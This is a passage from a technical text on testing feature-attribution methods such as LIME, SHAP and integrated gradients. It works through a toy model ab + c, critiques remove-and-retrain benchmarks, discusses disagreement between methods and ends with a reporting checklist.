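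Comparing the model's output with the surrogate's prediction for the input itself takes even less work, because LIME returns that prediction. In the example, the surrogate predicts 3.42 and the model outputs 5. An average error can hide such a miss. Koriche and colleagues also measure how far the model's output differs from f(x) on altered inputs that the surrogate scores the same as x. By this measure, LIME consistently did worse than their own methods, whose surrogates must match f(x) exactly.

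R² can be low even when the fit is accurate if the output is almost flat, because tiny errors are then large relative to the variance. R² can also be high when the coefficients are wrong as contributions, since a good local fit only supports using them as slopes. A line fitted to the fresh samples has the correct slopes and an R² of 0.97, but multiplying those slopes by the inputs gives 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9 instead of 5.

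### Repeated runs

LIME draws random samples, so the user should run it about ten times with different seeds. *OptiLIME* summarizes these runs with two indices. One checks whether LIME selects the same features each time, and the other checks whether each feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs.

With 5,000 samples, the coefficient of a in the example varies by about 0.03 between runs, so LIME would easily pass a repeatability test even though its average of 0.74 is far from the true slope of 2. Rerunning LIME detects sampling error but misses any error that every run shares. Changes that make the coefficients more stable can also make the explanation less accurate. On a one-feature curve, *OptiLIME* found that widening the kernel made the coefficients more repeatable but the fit worse.

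KernelSHAP also needs repeated runs when it samples feature combinations, preferably with different background rows too. Input-times-gradient gives the same result every time, so repeating it does not show whether the explanation is correct.

### A sweep of kernel widths

If the model is nearly linear around the input, LIME's raw coefficients should barely depend on the kernel width. In the example, some of them do:

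| Kernel width | Coefficient of a and of b | Coefficient of c | LIME's own R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.74 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 |

The sweep also shows which coefficients to distrust. The coefficients of a and b change with the width, so no single number describes their effects, and their rank relative to c reverses at a width of 1. The coefficient of c stays at 1 because the slope in c is the same everywhere.

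A narrow sweep can mislead, because someone who tried only widths between 3 and 10 would see c far ahead every time. At very small widths, the ridge penalty can distort the coefficients. The table assumes unlimited samples and no penalty, but with 5,000 samples and a width of 0.5, the default penalty would shrink all three coefficients by roughly 30%. *OptiLIME* recommends removing the penalty, since it is usually used to control noise and the model's outputs contain none.

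To try several widths, a user can save LIME's samples and the model's predictions and repeat only the regression, because the samples do not depend on the width. This addresses the objection in *Green LIME* that running LIME repeatedly to find a width is inefficient.

The sweep does not identify the right width. *OptiLIME* suggests choosing a target R², such as 0.9, and taking the largest width that reaches it. In the example that width is about 0.84, which gives a and b coefficients of about 1.2. This restores the correct ranking but still understates both slopes by about 40%. Sampling around the input, as some of the repaired methods do, would give the correct slope of 2 for both.

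### The input-times-gradient gap

For a model with gradients, the next check is to compare the sum of the input-times-gradient scores with the change in output:

gap = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)]

In the example, the gap is 9 − 5 = 4. Any nonzero gap proves that the slopes change somewhere between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey give a case where the gap has the opposite sign, 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output has risen by 0.993 from a baseline of zero, but the score is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened.

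A user cannot tell from the gap whether a curve or an interaction caused it, and errors can cancel to leave a gap of zero. The function (a − b)², which matches exclusive-or on zeros and ones, has a gap of zero at (1, 1). Every ReLU network without biases also has a gap of zero when the baseline is zero.

The same check is almost useless for SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores have the right sum by design, because it can only reveal calculation errors, such as too few integration steps. Sarpong and Commey call it trivial for such methods. Nanduri and colleagues nevertheless define SHAP's fidelity by how closely the scores, added to the average output, reproduce the prediction. They report a fidelity of 1.00 for a network that detects faults in power systems and conclude that the explanations are faithful, but shuffling each explanation's scores among the features would leave the sum,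 and therefore the fidelity, unchanged.

### The second difference

The four-way difference behind the pairwise interaction scores is also a direct test for interaction, and it needs only four runs of the model. With a′ and b′ as the baseline values and the other features fixed, it is

f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

In the example, for a and b, with c fixed at 1, this is 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4, which is the whole product term. For a and c, with b fixed at 2, it is 5 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 0.

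Tsang and colleagues explain geometrically that the second difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points. Each feature takes only two values, so any additive function gives a difference of zero, however curved it is. If the input-times-gradient gap is large but every second difference is zero, the likely cause is curvature in the function.

A result of zero rules out an interaction only at those four points. If the model computed abd and d were zero, the test would miss the interaction between a and b. Archipelago therefore repeats the test with the other features at the baseline. With 20 features, testing all 190 pairs takes only 422 model runs, because the pairs share many of them. Adding a few other real inputs as baselines would cover more of the function.

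The test should use the logit, because saturation makes features interact in the probability. The test can create unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. A trained network rarely gives exactly zero, so the user needs to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance, for example by adding noise features.

### Noise features added before retraining

In the last check, the user adds columns that cannot matter, such as randomly shuffled copies of real ones, and retrains the same kind of model. A real feature that scores no higher than the added columns has not been shown to matter.

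Suppose we add 17 noise columns to the example and the new model still computes ab + c exactly. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and exact SHAP all give the added columns zero attribution. LIME's default kernel widens, and its coefficients for a and b fall from 0.74 to 0.16. If LIME keeps all 20 features and each noise value is about 1 in size, the noise columns receive about a tenth of the attribution after we multiply the coefficients by the inputs. This would be hard to notice from R², because the noise columns' coefficients lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

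A trained network may use the noise columns, in which case giving them credit is correct. The user can test this by changing a noise column and querying the model. If the output does not change, the explanation is wrong to give that column any credit. The noise-column check examines a new model rather than the one in use, and it cannot show whether the explanation divides credit correctly among the real features.

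### Why remove-and-retrain is weak evidence

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a different test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which many papers use. The test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall counts in the explanation's favor.

Without retraining, a model can fail on altered inputs merely because they look unlike its training data. A demonstration in the 2018 paper uses data with 16 features, four of them informative, and a ranking that puts those four last. After retraining, accuracy correctly stays level until the test has removed all 12 uninformative features.

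Katakam ran the test on two public datasets. Adult Income has 104 columns after encoding, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Credit Card Default has 23 columns. For each method, Katakam averaged the absolute scores over the training examples to get one ranking for the whole dataset, then replaced the top 5% to 50% of the columns with their means and retrained the network. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better.

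| Method | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The methods' scores differ by at most 0.0065 on Adult and 0.0091 on Credit. Divided by the width of the removal range, 0.5, these gaps are average accuracy differences of 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points. LIME has the best score on Credit, although its rank correlation on the constructed interaction task is half of SHAP's. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features on these datasets.

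Remove-and-retrain can miss the errors that the constructed tasks exposed, because it relies on attributions averaged over many inputs. On the interaction task, LIME gave the average informative feature 6.2% of the attribution and the average noise feature 4.5%. Chance can easily hide such a small difference in a single explanation, but over hundreds of explanations the chance errors even out, and the informative features could rise to the top. Similarly, in the example ab + c, LIME, SHAP and input-times-gradient all rank c above a and b when averaged over the data, so they would get identical results from remove-and-retrain, even though their scores for a given input differ widely.

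Accuracy was also an insensitive measure here. About 22% of the customers in the Credit data defaulted, so always predicting "no default" is right about 78% of the time. Katakam's network was 77.4% accurate before the test removed anything. On Adult, removing the top 5% to 10% of columns raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82% for every method except LIME. Katakam attributes this to correlated columns that can replace the missing ones, though less overfitting could have the same effect.

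A good score need not reflect the model at all. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this using a task with two yes-or-no features, where the label is x₁. A rule that discards the explanation and always ranks x₁ first gets the best possible score but contains no information about what the model uses. They also blurred the attribution maps of image classifiers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test rewards removing whole patches. When half of each bird photograph was deleted at random, a retrained network was 71% accurate if the deletion was pixel by pixel, but only 28% if it was a single rectangle.

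Tables have no patches to blur, so this bias does not directly apply to them. In images, the shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label, so *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the mask from that in the remaining pixels. Katakam's version avoids this leak because it removes the same columns from every row.

#### Are the real tasks nearly additive?

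The results may also be close because income and default depend on the features mostly through separate effects. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) predicts that LIME and SHAP will give similar results for such additive models. Katakam's results are compatible with this possibility but barely support it, because the test could have missed large differences between individual explanations.

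Several experiments would help to decide:

- **Test the task.** Train an additive model on the same data. If it predicts as well as the best model that allows interactions, the task is close to additive.
- **Test the network.** Measure how much of the variance in its logit an additive function can capture, and compute second differences for many applicants. A network can learn interactions that the task does not need.
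- **Compare the explanations.** Calculate how well the methods agree on each applicant before any averaging.
- **Test the test.** Keep the Adult columns but generate new labels from a formula with strong interactions. If remove-and-retrain still cannot separate the methods, their close scores say little about the original task.

The last experiment seems the most useful, because without it nobody knows what a difference of 0.01 means.

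### When methods disagree

Practitioners commonly run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and mostly ignored the exact values. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that gave bankruptcy opposite signs.

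The researchers then compared six methods on real data. On a network trained on reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Some of the reported agreement was unavoidable, because two lists of the top five features out of seven must share at least three.

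Much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities, not because any of them failed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which return slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did input-times-gradient and integrated gradients, which return contributions. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

Disagreement does not show which method is wrong, and users have no good way to decide. In 86% of responses in a follow-up study, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option. A majority vote would not help, since methods can fail in the same way, as integrated gradients and SHAP do for an exclusive-or with a zero baseline. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023)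 does by making it a training objective. Such a model may be simpler to explain, but agreement is then no longer an independent check.

Sarpong and Commey suggest investigating a disagreement between two explanation methods in a fixed order. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat absent features alike, and finally that more samples or steps would not change either result. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

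Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, offer a way to locate the cause. In their example,

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that measures the effect of x₁ alone gives it zero, because the two cases cancel. A method that measures the effect of removing x₁ from the full input gives it 3x₁x₂. If we split the data by x₂, both methods return 3x₁ in one half and −3x₁ in the other. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically, and the feature it splits on points to the interaction behind the disagreement. A similar split on x₃ resolves a disagreement that arises because x₃ and x₄ are correlated. But each score now compares the input only with others in its own region, which may not be the comparison the user wanted.

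### What a report should state

To run these checks or interpret their results, readers need to know how the explanation was computed, and even Katakam's comparison does not specify some of LIME's settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. The table shows a shortened version, filled in for the LIME explanation of ab + c.

| What to state | Example |
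|---|---|
| Model and output, including logit or probability for a classifier | The value of ab + c at (2, 2, 1) |
| Features, and any grouping, binning or rescaling of scores | Three raw features, no binning, all kept; signed coefficients, not multiplied by the inputs |
| Baseline or background data | None for the coefficients; zero if the reader converts them to contributions |
| How the method alters or replaces features | Independent normal samples around the training mean |
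| Settings, sample size and random seeds | Kernel width 1.30, 5,000 samples, ridge penalty 1, ten listed seeds |
| Guarantees that hold or fail | No completeness: coefficients times inputs sum to 3.98, not 5 |
| Whether the explanation changes when random weights replace the trained ones | Not applicable to a formula; essential for a network, though passing proves little |
| Measured fit and stability | R² of −0.44 on fresh samples with a standard deviation of 0.5; coefficients vary by up to about 0.03 between runs |
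| Known failures that apply | a and b interact (second difference 4), so their rank relative to c depends on the kernel width |
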